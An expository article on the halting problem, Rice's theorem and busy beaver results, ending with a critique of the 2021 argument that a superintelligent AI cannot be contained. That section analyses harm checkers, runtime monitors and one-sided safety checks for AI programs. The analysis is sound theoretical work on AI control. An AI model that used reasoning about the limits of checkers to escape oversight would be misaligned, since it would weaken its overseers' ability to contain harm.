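# The halting problem and Rice's theorem as limits on predicting programs

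## What Turing and Rice proved

The halting problem is the task of telling, for any computer program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. No program can do this correctly in every case. The result goes back to the English mathematician Alan Turing, whose *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) was one of the founding papers of computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what mechanical procedures can work out. The American logician Henry Gordon Rice extended it in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953). He showed that no general method can tell from a program's text whether what it computes has a given property, unless that property holds for all programs or for none. Both results are theorems, so faster computers will not overturn them, though how much they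 rule out in practice depends on their exact terms.

### Programs, inputs and decision problems

A program is a finite text of instructions, and its input is the data it starts from. Some programs stop on every input, some stop on none, and many stop on some inputs but not others. For example, a program that repeatedly subtracts 1 from its input and stops when it reaches exactly zero will stop on 5 but run forever on −5.

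To prove anything about all programs, Turing needed an exact definition of what a program can do. He modeled it on a person calculating with pencil and paper. A Turing machine has a tape of unlimited length, divided into squares that are blank or carry one symbol each, and at any moment the machine is in one of a finite number of states. For each state and each symbol on the current square, a fixed table lists what to write there, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. Turing argued that this device can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following rules, since a person too can tell apart only finitely many symbols and be in only finitely many states of mind. He conceded that arguments of this kind are fundamentally appeals to intuition. The claim has held up well, since ordinary programming languages compute exactly what Turing machines compute,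 given enough memory. A language or system that can express and run any program is called Turing-complete.

Turing also showed how to encode any machine's table as a single whole number. One of his examples, a four-state machine that prints 010101 endlessly, becomes the 47-digit number 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. A program is then data, and one program can take another as its input. Turing used this to design a universal machine. Like a laptop running downloaded software, this single fixed machine reads the description of any other machine from its tape and prints whatever that machine would print.

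A decision problem is a class of yes-or-no questions, usually an infinite one, such as "is *n* a prime number?" for every whole number *n*. The problem is decidable if one program always stops with the correct answer for every question in the class, and undecidable otherwise. These terms describe the whole class, not a single question in it. Whether one particular program halts on one particular input is decidable only in a trivial sense, because either "print yes" or "print no" is a program that gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which.

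### The program that does the opposite

Suppose somebody has written a halting checker, HALTS(p, x), which always stops, returning "yes" if program p halts on input x and "no" if it does not. Another program can then use the checker as a subroutine:

```
D(p):                         # p is the text of a program
    if HALTS(p, p) = "yes":   # would p halt on its own text?
        loop forever
    else:
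        stop
D(D)                          # now run D on its own text
```

D takes the text of a program, uses the checker to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Any program's text can be used as its own input (a word counter can count the words in its own source code), and the last line runs D on its own text. If HALTS(D, D) returns "yes", D loops forever, so the checker was wrong. If HALTS(D, D) returns "no", D halts at once, so the checker was wrong again. The checker has to return one or the other, so a checker that is always right cannot exist.

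Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing Prove the Undecidability of the Halting Problem?*, give this as one of the most common modern proofs and point out that the result holds for essentially any notion of computation, not only Turing machines. The proof also applies to each candidate checker separately. For any program advertised as a halting checker, one can write a corresponding D on which the checker will either give a wrong answer or never finish. Adding D to the checker as a special case does not help, because the amended checker is a different program with its own D.

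The contradiction rules out a program that computes whether any given program terminates, but not the function that such a program would compute. People who knew the subject have confused the two. In 1965 the British computer scientist Christopher Strachey published a version of the proof, a few lines long, in *The Computer Journal* and concluded that the function giving "true" for programs that terminate and "false" for the rest cannot exist. As E. G. Daylight recounts on the website Dijkstra's Cry, a reader named H. G. ApSimon correctly objected that the function exists by definition, since every program either terminates or does not.

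### Turing's digits

Turing's paper contains nothing like D. He wanted machines that compute real numbers such as π by printing their digits forever, so for him a machine that stopped had failed. He called a machine circle-free if it prints infinitely many 0s and 1s, and circular if it prints only finitely many. Despite the name, a circular machine need not be stuck in a loop. Hamkins and Nenu give the example of a program that searches for twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2) and prints one digit for each pair. If there were only finitely many such pairs, the program would be circular, even though it would keep searching new numbers forever.

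Suppose that some program could recognise the circle-free machines. One could then go through the whole numbers in order, throw out every number that does not describe a circle-free machine, and call the survivors p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. Every endless digit sequence that any machine can print now has a row in one infinite table. The top left corner might look like this, with two of Turing's own example sequences in the first two rows and invented ones below:

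| | 1st digit | 2nd digit | 3rd digit | 4th digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | **0** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p₂ | 0 | **0** | 1 | 0 |
| p₃ | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 |
| p₄ | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| diagonal, flipped | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom line is the diagonal with each 0 changed to a 1 and each 1 to a 0. This new sequence differs from the first row in the first place, from the second row in the second place, and so on, and therefore matches no row in the table. Yet a machine with the supposed recogniser could print it. To get the *n*th digit, the machine uses the recogniser to find pₙ, runs pₙ until its *n*th digit appears, and prints the other digit. Every step finishes because pₙ is circle-free. The new machine is therefore also circle-free and must have a row, say the *k*th, but then its *k*th digit would have to be the opposite of itself. The recogniser's existence was the only assumption, so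 no such recogniser can exist.

Turing thought this proof "perfectly sound" but worried that it would leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong". He therefore included a variant in which the machine copies the diagonal digits without flipping them. This machine works until it reaches its own row. There its instructions amount to computing its own first *k* digits and then writing down the *k*th, so it needs the *k*th digit before it can write it. It hangs and prints no more digits, although its construction guaranteed that it would print infinitely many.

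Turing then considered a simpler question, whether a given machine ever prints a given symbol, such as 0. He showed that a program able to answer it could also determine which machines are circle-free, so no such program exists. He used this result to answer David Hilbert's Entscheidungsproblem, named in his paper's title, by showing that no mechanical procedure can tell whether a given formula of logic is provable.

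The printing problem is equivalent to the halting problem, because a machine can be changed to stop when it prints the symbol, or to print a special symbol just before it stops. But the halting problem in its present form came later. Hamkins and Nenu find it, together with the self-referential proof, in Stephen Kleene's *Introduction to Metamathematics* (1952), and they credit the name to Martin Davis's *Computability and Unsolvability* (1958). Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, found the name in print a year before Davis's book, in a text by Hartley Rogers, who had Davis's manuscript and credited the problem to Turing. Turing evidently knew a proof about ordinary programs by 1953, since Strachey recalled hearing one from him in a railway carriage that year, though he soon forgot the details.

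Lucas concludes that it is a mistake to credit Turing with the halting theorem. Hamkins and Nenu write that Turing "essentially proved" it, which seems fairer because the theorem follows in one line from his result about printing.

### Rice's theorem

Halting is one fact about a program among many that a user might want to know in advance. Rice's theorem covers a very large family of them. A semantic property is one that depends only on what a program computes, that is, on which inputs lead to an output and what the outputs are. If two programs agree on all of that, then either both have the property or both lack it, however differently their texts read. "Halts on every input" is a semantic property, and so is "outputs 7 on some input"; an argument from 2021 treats harm to people in much the same way. A semantic property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem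 is then short:

> No nontrivial semantic property of programs is decidable.

Rice worked with sets of whole numbers that a program can list, and with classes of such sets, but the result is the same. He took it to mean that no effective general method exists for getting "any information" from a program about the set it lists. He added that special methods will exist for particular functions.

The usual proof is a reduction: it shows that a checker for the property would yield a checker for halting. Take any nontrivial semantic property, and suppose for now that a program which never halts on any input lacks it. Since the property is nontrivial, some program A has it. Now let somebody ask whether a machine M halts on an input x. Write a new program B, which does the following with its own input y:

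1. Run M on x, and throw the result away.
2. Run A on y, and output whatever A outputs.

If M halts on x, B finishes the first step and then computes what A computes, so it has the property. If M does not halt on x, B never reaches the second step for any input y. It then computes what the never-halting program computes, so it lacks the property. B therefore has the property if and only if M halts on x, and a checker for the property could be used to decide whether M halts on x. This requires only writing the text of B, which always takes a finite time, and not running it. Since no halting checker exists, no checker for the property exists either.

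In the remaining case, the never-halting program has the property. We then choose as A a program that lacks it, which again must exist, and build B as before. B now has the property if and only if M does *not* halt on x, so we reverse the checker's answer to learn whether M halts.

The property "outputs 7 on some input" is a simple example. A program that never halts outputs nothing, so it lacks the property, and A can be the one-line program "output 7". B is then "run M on x, then output 7". Suppose M searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so a checker that could tell whether B ever outputs 7 would settle the conjecture. The never-halting program has the opposite property, "never outputs 7", and "output 7" does not, so the second form of the proof applies, with the same B.

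Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 500 lines or contains a certain instruction. These are easy to decide, and two programs that compute the same thing can differ in them. The theorem also does not cover behaviour within a fixed number of steps. Whether a program halts within its first 1,000 steps can be decided by running it for that long, and the property is not semantic because a fast program and a slow one may compute the same function. Properties outside the theorem can still be undecidable. Whether a program ever reaches line 12 is not a semantic property, but deciding it would solve the halting problem, because a program that runs M just before line 12 reaches that line exactly when M halts.

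### Why "yes" is easier than "no"

If a program halts, running it for long enough will confirm that it does. But no amount of waiting can show that a program runs forever, because one that is still running after a billion steps may stop at the next step.

It is sometimes possible to tell that a program will never halt. If a machine's state, its position and the whole content of its tape ever match those at an earlier moment, the machine is in a loop and will never halt. As Hamkins and Nenu point out, the difficulty of the halting problem therefore lies entirely with programs that run for ever without repeating themselves, such as a search through larger and larger numbers. Mathematicians can prove that many of these never halt, but no single method finds a correct proof in every case. If one did, we could alternate between running a step of the method and a step of the program. Eventually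 either the program would halt or the method would find a proof that it never does, so the two together would solve the halting problem. Turing observed something similar about the sequence that records, number by number, which machines are circle-free. He wrote that perhaps any given stretch of it can be calculated, "but not by a uniform process", and that past a certain point an essentially new method would be needed to get more digits.

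If we knew an upper limit on how many steps a halting program of a given size can run, we could prove that a program of that size never halts by running it past the limit. The busy beaver numbers are interesting because they give such limits, but no program can compute these limits for all sizes.

Some properties covered by Rice's theorem have the same asymmetry. One can confirm that a program outputs 7 on some input by running it on all inputs in rotation, a few steps at a time, until one run outputs 7. No method can confirm, for every program that never outputs 7, that it never will. More generally, one violation disproves a claim that a program will never do a certain thing, but a series of runs without a violation usually doesn't prove it. Whether a program halts on every input is harder still, because neither a yes nor a no can be confirmed in general.

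Rice based his original proof on this asymmetry. Suppose a method can confirm that a set has some property whenever it does. The confirmation comes after a finite time, when the program that lists the set has produced only finitely many members, so whatever it lists later cannot change the result. Any larger set, including the set of all whole numbers, must then have the property too. (The method could also read the program's text instead of watching its output, but much of the work in Rice's paper goes into showing that this doesn't help.) If a property is decidable, both its presence and its absence can be confirmed. If it were also nontrivial, some sets would have it and others would lack it, so the set of all whole numbers would both have it and lack it, which is impossible.

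### Keeping a checker

The theorems rule out a checker that takes any program as input, always stops, and always gives a definite and correct verdict. A checker is possible if any of these requirements is dropped, and in each case the argument with D fails at an identifiable step.

A checker can decide halting if the programs are suitably restricted. In a language whose only loops run for a number of rounds set in advance, every program halts, so the checker can always answer "yes". Nobody can write D in that language, because D needs an endless loop. A checker can also decide halting for a machine with a fixed amount of memory and no outside input. Such a machine has only finitely many configurations, so it must either stop or repeat one, and a checker with enough memory of its own can find out which. This can take an impractical amount of computation, since a million on-off switches have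 2^1,000,000 configurations, a number with about 300,000 digits.

Even when programs are restricted so that they always halt, other questions about their behavior can remain undecidable. Rice proved that his theorem still holds when all the programs halt on every input, and even when they compute only primitive recursive functions, which can be computed using only loops whose length is set before they start. For example, suppose a program takes a number *n*, runs M on x for *n* steps, and outputs 7 if M has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. This program always halts, and it outputs 7 on some input if and only if M halts on x. A general method for deciding whether such programs output 7 on any of their infinitely many inputs would therefore solve the halting problem.

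Whether a program halts within a time limit, say a million steps, can be decided by running it for that long, but there is no general shortcut. Suppose a checker could always answer in far fewer steps than the limit, and build D from it. If the checker returned "yes" for D, D would loop; if it returned "no", D would halt within the limit. Either answer would be wrong. A correct checker must therefore take roughly as long as the limit when given D. By the time D halts, the limit has passed, so "no" was correct.

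The remaining way is to allow the answer "don't know". A one-sided checker may decline to give a verdict, but its "safe" verdicts are always right. "Safe" may mean "halts", "never outputs 7", or any other property its users care about. Suppose a halting checker always stops and is never wrong when it answers "yes" or "no", and the D built from it is run on its own text. The checker cannot return "yes" or "no", for the reasons given above, so it returns "don't know", and D, which loops only on a "yes", halts. A person following the argument can see that D halts, even though the checker cannot determine this. A rule for this D can be added, but the new checker has its own D, and so on without end. Compilers that check for type errors, such as adding a number to a name, make the same trade-off. In a language with a sound type system, they reject some programs that would have run without fault,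 but no program they accept makes a type error.

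## Small Turing machines whose halting has been settled one by one

When a checker answers "don't know" for some programs, people can try to settle those one at a time. Researchers have gone furthest with this for very small Turing machines that start on a blank tape. They usually measure progress with the busy beaver function S(*n*), which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. S(*n*) is the largest number of steps that a machine with *n* states and two symbols, 0 and 1, can take from a blank tape before it halts, excluding machines that never halt.

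A program that computed S(*n*) for every *n* would solve the halting problem. To find out whether a machine M halts on an input x, one could build a two-symbol machine that writes x on the blank tape and then does what M does, count its states, compute S for that number, and run the machine for that many steps. If it has not halted by then, it never will. Since no program solves the halting problem, no program computes S(*n*) for every *n*. An overestimate would work as well as the exact value, so no computable function exceeds S(*n*) for every *n* either.

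This does not stop anyone from finding S(*n*) for a particular *n*, since each value is just a number. By 1983 mathematicians had proved that S(1) = 1, S(2) = 6, S(3) = 21 and S(4) = 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. This is its whole table, in which "1RB" means "write 1, move right, go to state B":

| State | reads 0 | reads 1 |
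|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LC |
| B | 1RC | 1RB |
| C | 1RD | 0LE |
| D | 1LA | 1LD |
| E | halts | 0LA |

Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that this machine was the five-state winner. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues proved that it was, in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025). Their collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, worked mostly in an online chat, and most of its contributors had no academic post.

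### Deciding 181,385,789 machines

Each of the ten entries in a five-state table can take 21 values (a combination of two symbols, two directions and five states, or no rule), which makes about 16.7 trillion tables. Many of them differ only in the names of the states or in rules that the machine never uses. The proof therefore starts by running a machine with an empty table. Whenever the machine reaches a missing rule, the enumeration branches into every way of filling it in, except those that only rename states. It leaves the other entries empty until a run reaches them. This left 181,385,789 machines.

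Each machine then went through a series of programs called deciders. A decider returns "halts", "never halts" or "unknown", and a machine marked "unknown" goes on to the next decider. A modern computer can easily simulate the machines that halt, since they all do so within 47,176,870 steps. The hard part was proving that the others never halt.

Almost all of the deciders rest on one idea. A machine's configuration at a given moment consists of its state, its position and the content of its tape. The set of configurations that a machine actually visits may be infinite and hard to describe, so the decider looks for a larger set with a simpler description and checks three things:

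1. The starting configuration is in the set.
2. From any configuration in the set, one step of the machine leads to another configuration in the set.
3. The machine does not halt in any configuration in the set.

By the first two conditions the machine can never leave the set, and by the third it can never halt. A three-state machine made up for the purpose shows how this works:

| State | reads 0 | reads 1 |
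|---|---|---|
| A | 1LB | 1RA |
| B | 1RC | 1LB |
| C | halts | 1RA |

This machine sweeps back and forth over a row of 1s and adds another 1 at each end. It would halt if it ever read a 0 in state C. For the larger set, take the blank starting tape together with every configuration that has a single unbroken row of 1s, of any length, and the machine in one of these positions:

- in state A, on the row or on the first blank square to its right;
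- in state B, on the row or on the first blank square to its left;
- in state C, on the row.

The first step writes a single 1 and leaves the machine just to the left of it in state B. This configuration is in the set. In state B the machine moves left to the blank square, writes a 1, steps back onto the row and enters state C. In state C it reads a 1, moves right and enters state A. In state A it moves right to the blank square at the other end, writes a 1, steps back onto the row and enters state B. No step leads out of the set, and the machine never reads a 0 in state C within the set, so it never halts.

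The set also contains configurations that never occur, such as state C in the middle of a long row, but these don't affect the proof. If we had allowed gaps in the row, though, the set would have been too large to be useful. It would have included state C reading a 0, so a decider using it would have had to return "unknown" for a machine that never halts. The deciders can therefore prove that a machine never halts, but a result of "unknown" doesn't mean that it halts. Much of the skill is in finding sets of the right size.

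### Skelet #1

Thirteen machines could not be settled by any decider, so each needed its own proof. Several are named after Skelet, the nickname of Georgi Georgiev, whose 2003 program left 43 five-state machines unsettled. Skelet #10 counts in a number system based on the Fibonacci numbers, and the proof for Skelet #17 takes almost 7,000 lines of code.

Skelet #1 eventually falls into a loop, but only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps of apparent chaos. A computer running a billion steps a second would need more than 10^35 years to reach the loop. Anyone watching the machine before then could not tell it from one that halts very late. Now that S(5) is known, running Skelet #1 for one step more than S(5) confirms in a moment that it never halts. But nobody could establish S(5) without first proving in some other way that Skelet #1 never halts.

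With so many machines, a reader also needs assurance that the proof hasn't skipped or misjudged any. Brady finished his proof for four states by going through long printouts of the remaining machines and determining "to the author's satisfaction" that none would stop. For five states, a contributor who goes by mxdys put together the full proof in Coq (since renamed Rocq), a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. For 12 of the 13 machines that the deciders could not settle, mxdys reused Coq proofs by Maja Kądziołka and Jason Yuen. The Coq proof establishes that the deciders are correct and then runs them along with the enumeration. It takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq has to read only a 121-line file with the definitions and the statement of the theorem.

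### Six states

Some six-state machines halt only after more steps than any computer could run through one by one. In June 2025 mxdys found a machine that halts after more steps than a tower of 11 million tens, each the exponent of the one below, and then another that runs far longer. *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes the change from five states to six as a leap "from the millions to beyond the bounds of observable reality". Even if S(6) were known, it would be too large to use as a time limit in practice.

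Some six-state machines also lead to hard problems in arithmetic. The best known is Antihydra, which researchers singled out in June 2024. In effect, it computes a sequence that starts at 8, in which an even number *x* is followed by 3*x*/2 and an odd one by (3*x* − 1)/2. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303. The machine also keeps a score that starts at 0, rises by 2 at every even number and falls by 1 at every odd number. It halts if and only if an odd number comes up when the score is 0. After the ten numbers above, the score is already 11.

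If each number were equally likely to be odd or even, independently of the others, the score would tend to rise. Let *p* be the chance that it ever falls one point below its present level. Half the time the next number is odd and the score falls one point immediately. Otherwise it rises by two and must then fall three points, which has probability *p*³. So *p* = 1/2 + *p*³/2, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.618. Blanchard and colleagues raise this to the power 1,073,720,885, an exponent based on the score reached so far, and get a chance of halting of about 4.84 × 10^−224,394,395.

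So almost nobody expects Antihydra to halt, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. The coin-flip model is only an approximation, because the numbers follow a fixed rule, and a poor model of this kind can predict that a machine is certain to halt when it provably never does. The game also resembles the Collatz problem, which asks whether repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd *x* with 3*x* + 1 always leads to 1. Researchers call machines like Antihydra Cryptids. Some of them probably do halt, and one six-state machine has an estimated 2/5 chance of halting.

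The number of unsettled six-state machines has nevertheless fallen quickly. According to BusyBeaverWiki, which collects the project's results, it fell from 1,416 on 28 November 2025 to 797 on 30 September 2026 and 608 on 30 October. These counts treat machines as one if settling one would settle the other, so the 608 represent 1,303 machines. A small part of the fall, in April, came from noticing more such equivalences. In September alone, the count dropped from 999 to 797. *TMBR* (2026), BusyBeaverWiki's research newsletter, lists the increasing use of AI solvers as a large factor in its issue for that month.

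AI systems have had clearer successes with related machines. In autumn 2026 contributors used OpenAI's GPT-6 and the AI theorem prover Aristotle to prove, in the proof assistant Lean, that 22 machines with two states and five symbols never halt. mxdys confirmed the proofs in Rocq on 3 November. In March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had proved that the last 140 unsettled programs of size 21 in Fractran, a language whose programs are lists of fractions, never halt. These results don't conflict with Turing's theorem, because an AI system that searches for proofs, combined with a program that checks them, is another one-sided checker and can improve a great deal without ever covering every machine.

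An AI system can also explain how a machine behaves without settling whether it halts. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. It runs a machine, looks for recurring patterns on the tape, guesses arithmetic rules that skip over many steps at once, and proves the rules in Lean. It found and proved exact Collatz-like rules for eleven six-state machines that nobody had analyzed in print. Each of these machines halts if and only if its arithmetic system reaches a certain configuration, and it is still unknown for all eleven whether that happens.

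### Machines that carry famous problems

People discovered Antihydra's arithmetic only after studying the machine, but one can also start from a problem and build a machine for it. This works for any claim that all whole numbers pass some test, provided that the test always finishes. The machine tries the numbers in turn and halts at the first failure. A machine with 25 states is enough for Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes, and a proof in Lean confirms that this machine works as intended. For a conjecture of Paul Erdős in number theory, 15 states are enough.

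Anyone who proves the value of S(25) must therefore account for the Goldbach machine, and so in effect settle a question that has been open since 1742. In principle, one could then run the machine for S(25) steps to see whether it halts, but that number is far too large, so the answer has to come from mathematics.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, is an example of this. It has an equivalent form that a machine can test number by number. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 744-state machine that halts if and only if the hypothesis is false, and Joseph M. Shunia described one with 120 states in a September 2026 preprint. On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis. Maier (2026) recounts in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge had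 worked with Claude and published the proof only as Lean code.

Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separate programs had checked the proof. This shows, without running either machine, that the 744-state machine never halts, and that Shunia's doesn't either if its construction is correct.

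### Undecidable and unprovable

The term "undecidable" applies only to whole classes of questions, because a program that just prints the right answer settles any single question, such as whether Antihydra halts. A given set of axioms may still not be enough to prove the answer to a single question.

The clearest examples come from set theory. Nearly all of mathematics can rest on a short list of axioms called ZF, or ZFC with the axiom of choice added. One can build a machine that goes through all possible proofs from the ZF axioms and halts if one ends in a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, meaning free of contradictions, the machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove this. Such a proof would amount to a proof in ZF that ZF is consistent, which Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this kind. Adding the axiom of choice makes no difference,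 since ZFC is consistent if ZF is.

If we add to ZF the assumption that ZF is consistent, we can immediately prove that the machine searching for a contradiction in ZF never halts. But the enlarged system, if consistent, cannot prove that the machine searching for a contradiction in it never halts. Unprovability is relative to a choice of axioms, whereas the halting problem as a whole is undecidable whatever axioms one accepts.

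Only machines that never halt can be unprovable in this way. If a machine halts, writing out its run step by step proves that it does, however long the run. So a proof that ZF can neither prove nor refute that Antihydra halts would also prove that Antihydra never halts. There is no evidence that Antihydra is such a case.

The ZF machine also limits which busy beaver values ZF can prove. Blanchard and colleagues cite a version with 748 states, so ZF, if consistent, cannot prove the value of S(748), although that value is a definite whole number. Aaronson reports in *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on* that a student named Riebel wrote out the argument carefully and reduced the number to 745, the smallest with that kind of support. Smaller machines have been proposed, but the sources disagree on the record. On 5 September 2026 a Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), put it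 at 549 states, while Blanchard and colleagues had already listed a 432-state machine as awaiting verification. Later that month a Twitter user announced machines with 387, 314 and then 256 states, the first of them found with GPT-6 Astra. A formal proof was still in progress at the end of September.

These are only upper limits, and ZF may be unable to prove the value of S for much smaller machines. Aaronson conjectures that ZF cannot prove the value of S(20), and that Peano arithmetic, a weaker set of axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove the value of S(10).

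## The 2021 argument that a superintelligent machine cannot be contained

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied the halting problem to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the most gifted people. They concluded that total containment of such a machine is impossible in principle because of limits inherent to computing. Their theorem is correct, but it is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

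### Harm, Control and HaltHarm

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. Containing the machine means stopping it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans, and letting it act otherwise. Without the second requirement, containment would be easy. People could seal the machine in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, but they would then lose its benefits.

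The task splits into two functions. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D would harm humans, and "false" if not. Control(R, D) calls Harm and blocks or allows the run accordingly. Control is trivial to write once somebody has written Harm, so everything depends on Harm. The proof that Harm cannot exist uses a third program, HaltHarm:

```
Control(R, D):
    if Harm(R, D) = "true":
        block R(D)
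    else:
        let R(D) run

HaltHarm(T, I):         # T is a Turing machine, I its input
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()        # harms people, and takes a finite time
```

Running T on I harms nobody, because a Turing machine only reads and writes its own tape. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if T halts on I. If Harm worked for every program and input, we could run Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) to find out whether T halts on I. No program can do that for every T and I, so no such Harm exists, which is the paper's Theorem 1. The usual proof of Rice's theorem uses the same construction, with program A in place of HarmHumans().

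The paper extends its argument from programs in general to a superintelligent machine by adding Assumption 2, that R and the state of the world are arbitrarily complex. R must therefore be able to simulate a universal machine, and D must include every input that a universal machine can run. R's language must also contain the operation HarmHumans(). From this the paper derives Corollary 3, that the containment problem is "incomputable": no single algorithm can solve every instance of it.

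Alfonseca and colleagues also write that Harm would have to simulate R in isolation, since checking for harm must not itself cause any. The proof does not use this claim, and not every checker has to simulate the program it checks. For example, many five-state Turing machines run forever without falling into a loop. Simulation could not have shown that they never halt, but the Busy Beaver Challenge's deciders proved it by finding, for each machine, a set of configurations that the machine cannot leave.

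### What counts as harm

Later in the paper, Alfonseca and colleagues cite Rice's theorem as showing that any nontrivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable, and give "harm humans" as an example. But Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties, and harm is not one of them. Two programs for an insulin pump may compute the same dose, one in a millisecond and the other in a day, and only the slow one endangers the patient. The command "open the valve" may be deadly only when the pipe is full. Including the state of the world in D accounts for the difference in the valve example, but not for the difference in running time between the pump programs.

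HaltHarm avoids this problem because it needs only one operation that is certain to do harm whenever it runs. Whether a program ever performs that operation is undecidable for the same reason as whether it ever reaches line 12. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, reuses the construction with a single forbidden operation, pictured as opening a safe. He also proves a more general result. If any rule judges programs only by their visible actions, and some programs comply with it while others don't, then no checker can decide for every program whether it complies. He acknowledges that a specified event is not a model of harm.

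If harm is a labelled operation, Control can let R run and block any call to HarmHumans(), without predicting what R will do. With HaltHarm, it would let T run and block the next line if T halted. Pérez-Acle lists runtime monitors of this kind among the mechanisms his theorems don't cover, because they change a program's execution instead of classifying the program beforehand. Real harm is much harder to intercept, since it may result from many steps that each look harmless. This difficulty in recognizing harm would remain even if somebody could solve the halting problem.

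Harm also counts in Theorem 1 however many steps the program takes to cause it. Suppose T is one of the six-state machines that halt only after more steps than any computer could run. HaltHarm then counts as harmful, though no computer could run it long enough to cause the harm. Whether a program causes harm within a fixed number of steps is decidable, as is whether it halts within that number.

### Errors that only refuse safe programs

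Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate solutions, but write that in the best case we would have to live with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. Those errors could all be refusals of safe programs, with no harmful machine let through. This would happen if Control let a program run only when a one-sided checker had found a proof that it is safe, and blocked it when the checker answered "don't know" or took too long.

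The theorem also doesn't imply any particular error rate. It guarantees that a checker that always answers either "harmful" or "safe" will be wrong about some program, but how often it is wrong depends on which programs people submit. If it is wrong only about programs that nobody writes, it will make no errors in use.

Pérez-Acle proves that every one-sided checker for his forbidden operation fails to clear infinitely many safe programs, so these programs never run. One of them is only slightly longer than the checker. It searches for a proof of its own safety that the checker would accept, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A one-sided checker can never accept such a proof, because the program would then perform the operation. The program therefore searches forever and never performs the operation, which makes it safe.

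How often a checker fails to recognize more ordinary safe programs is an empirical question. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small language. Methods that give a verdict only on conclusive evidence determined whether 98.2% of them were safe, and were never wrong. A cruder rule rejects any program that contains the forbidden operation, even in a part that never runs. On very simple machines, this rule accepted 71.9% of the safe ones with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. The eBPF system, which adds small programs to an operating system's kernel, makes a similar trade-off in daily use by admitting only those it can prove safe.

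We cannot infer from these figures how well a checker would work on a superintelligent machine. The checker might reject every design worth building, which would make it safe but useless, and Theorem 1 does not establish whether that would happen.

### Arbitrary programs and particular programs

Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts that no procedure can check every program for safety. But engineers work on particular programs, and they routinely predict some of what those programs will do. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Cohen (1984) had drawn the same distinction in *Cure of Computer Viruses*.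 He proved that no program can detect every virus by describing one that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector reports that it is not a virus. He then added that any particular virus can be detected by a particular scheme.

The objection is that although every checker gets some program wrong, it does not follow that all checkers get the same program wrong. For any single program with a single input, some checker is right, because any single question is decidable.

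One of the paper's illustrations has since become evidence for CSER's side. To show how hard containment would be in practice, Alfonseca and colleagues pointed to the busy beavers. About 40 five-state machines seemed never to halt, but nobody had proved it, and they thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligent machine would be even harder to inspect. In spring 2024, a little over three years after the paper came out, the Busy Beaver Challenge's proof settled all of these cases, which showed that they had been provable all along. Blanchard and colleagues report that the machines that had gone unsettled longest all run forever.

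A program's size is also a poor guide to how hard its behaviour is to predict. Nobody yet knows whether the six-state machine Antihydra halts, but Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that several thousand lines of C code always do what their specification prescribes. The code is that of seL4, a microkernel, which is the small part of an operating system that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware. This included proving that every call an application can make to the kernel finishes, which answers the halting question for all possible calls.

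The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Its proof has 200,000 lines, written for the proof assistant Isabelle, and took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into reusable tools and methods. The second stage of the proof alone, which connected a detailed design to the C code, uncovered 144 defects. Even a new feature that changed less than 5% of the code required about a person-year of further verification.

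The guarantee has gaps. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware all work correctly. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified. The proof shows only that the program meets its specification, so the specification must also be right. The team could write a specification for a kernel that was about a third as long as the C code, but nobody has a comparable one for "does not harm humans". The seL4 project has since reported that the company Proofcraft proved the correctness of a RISC-V version for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks.

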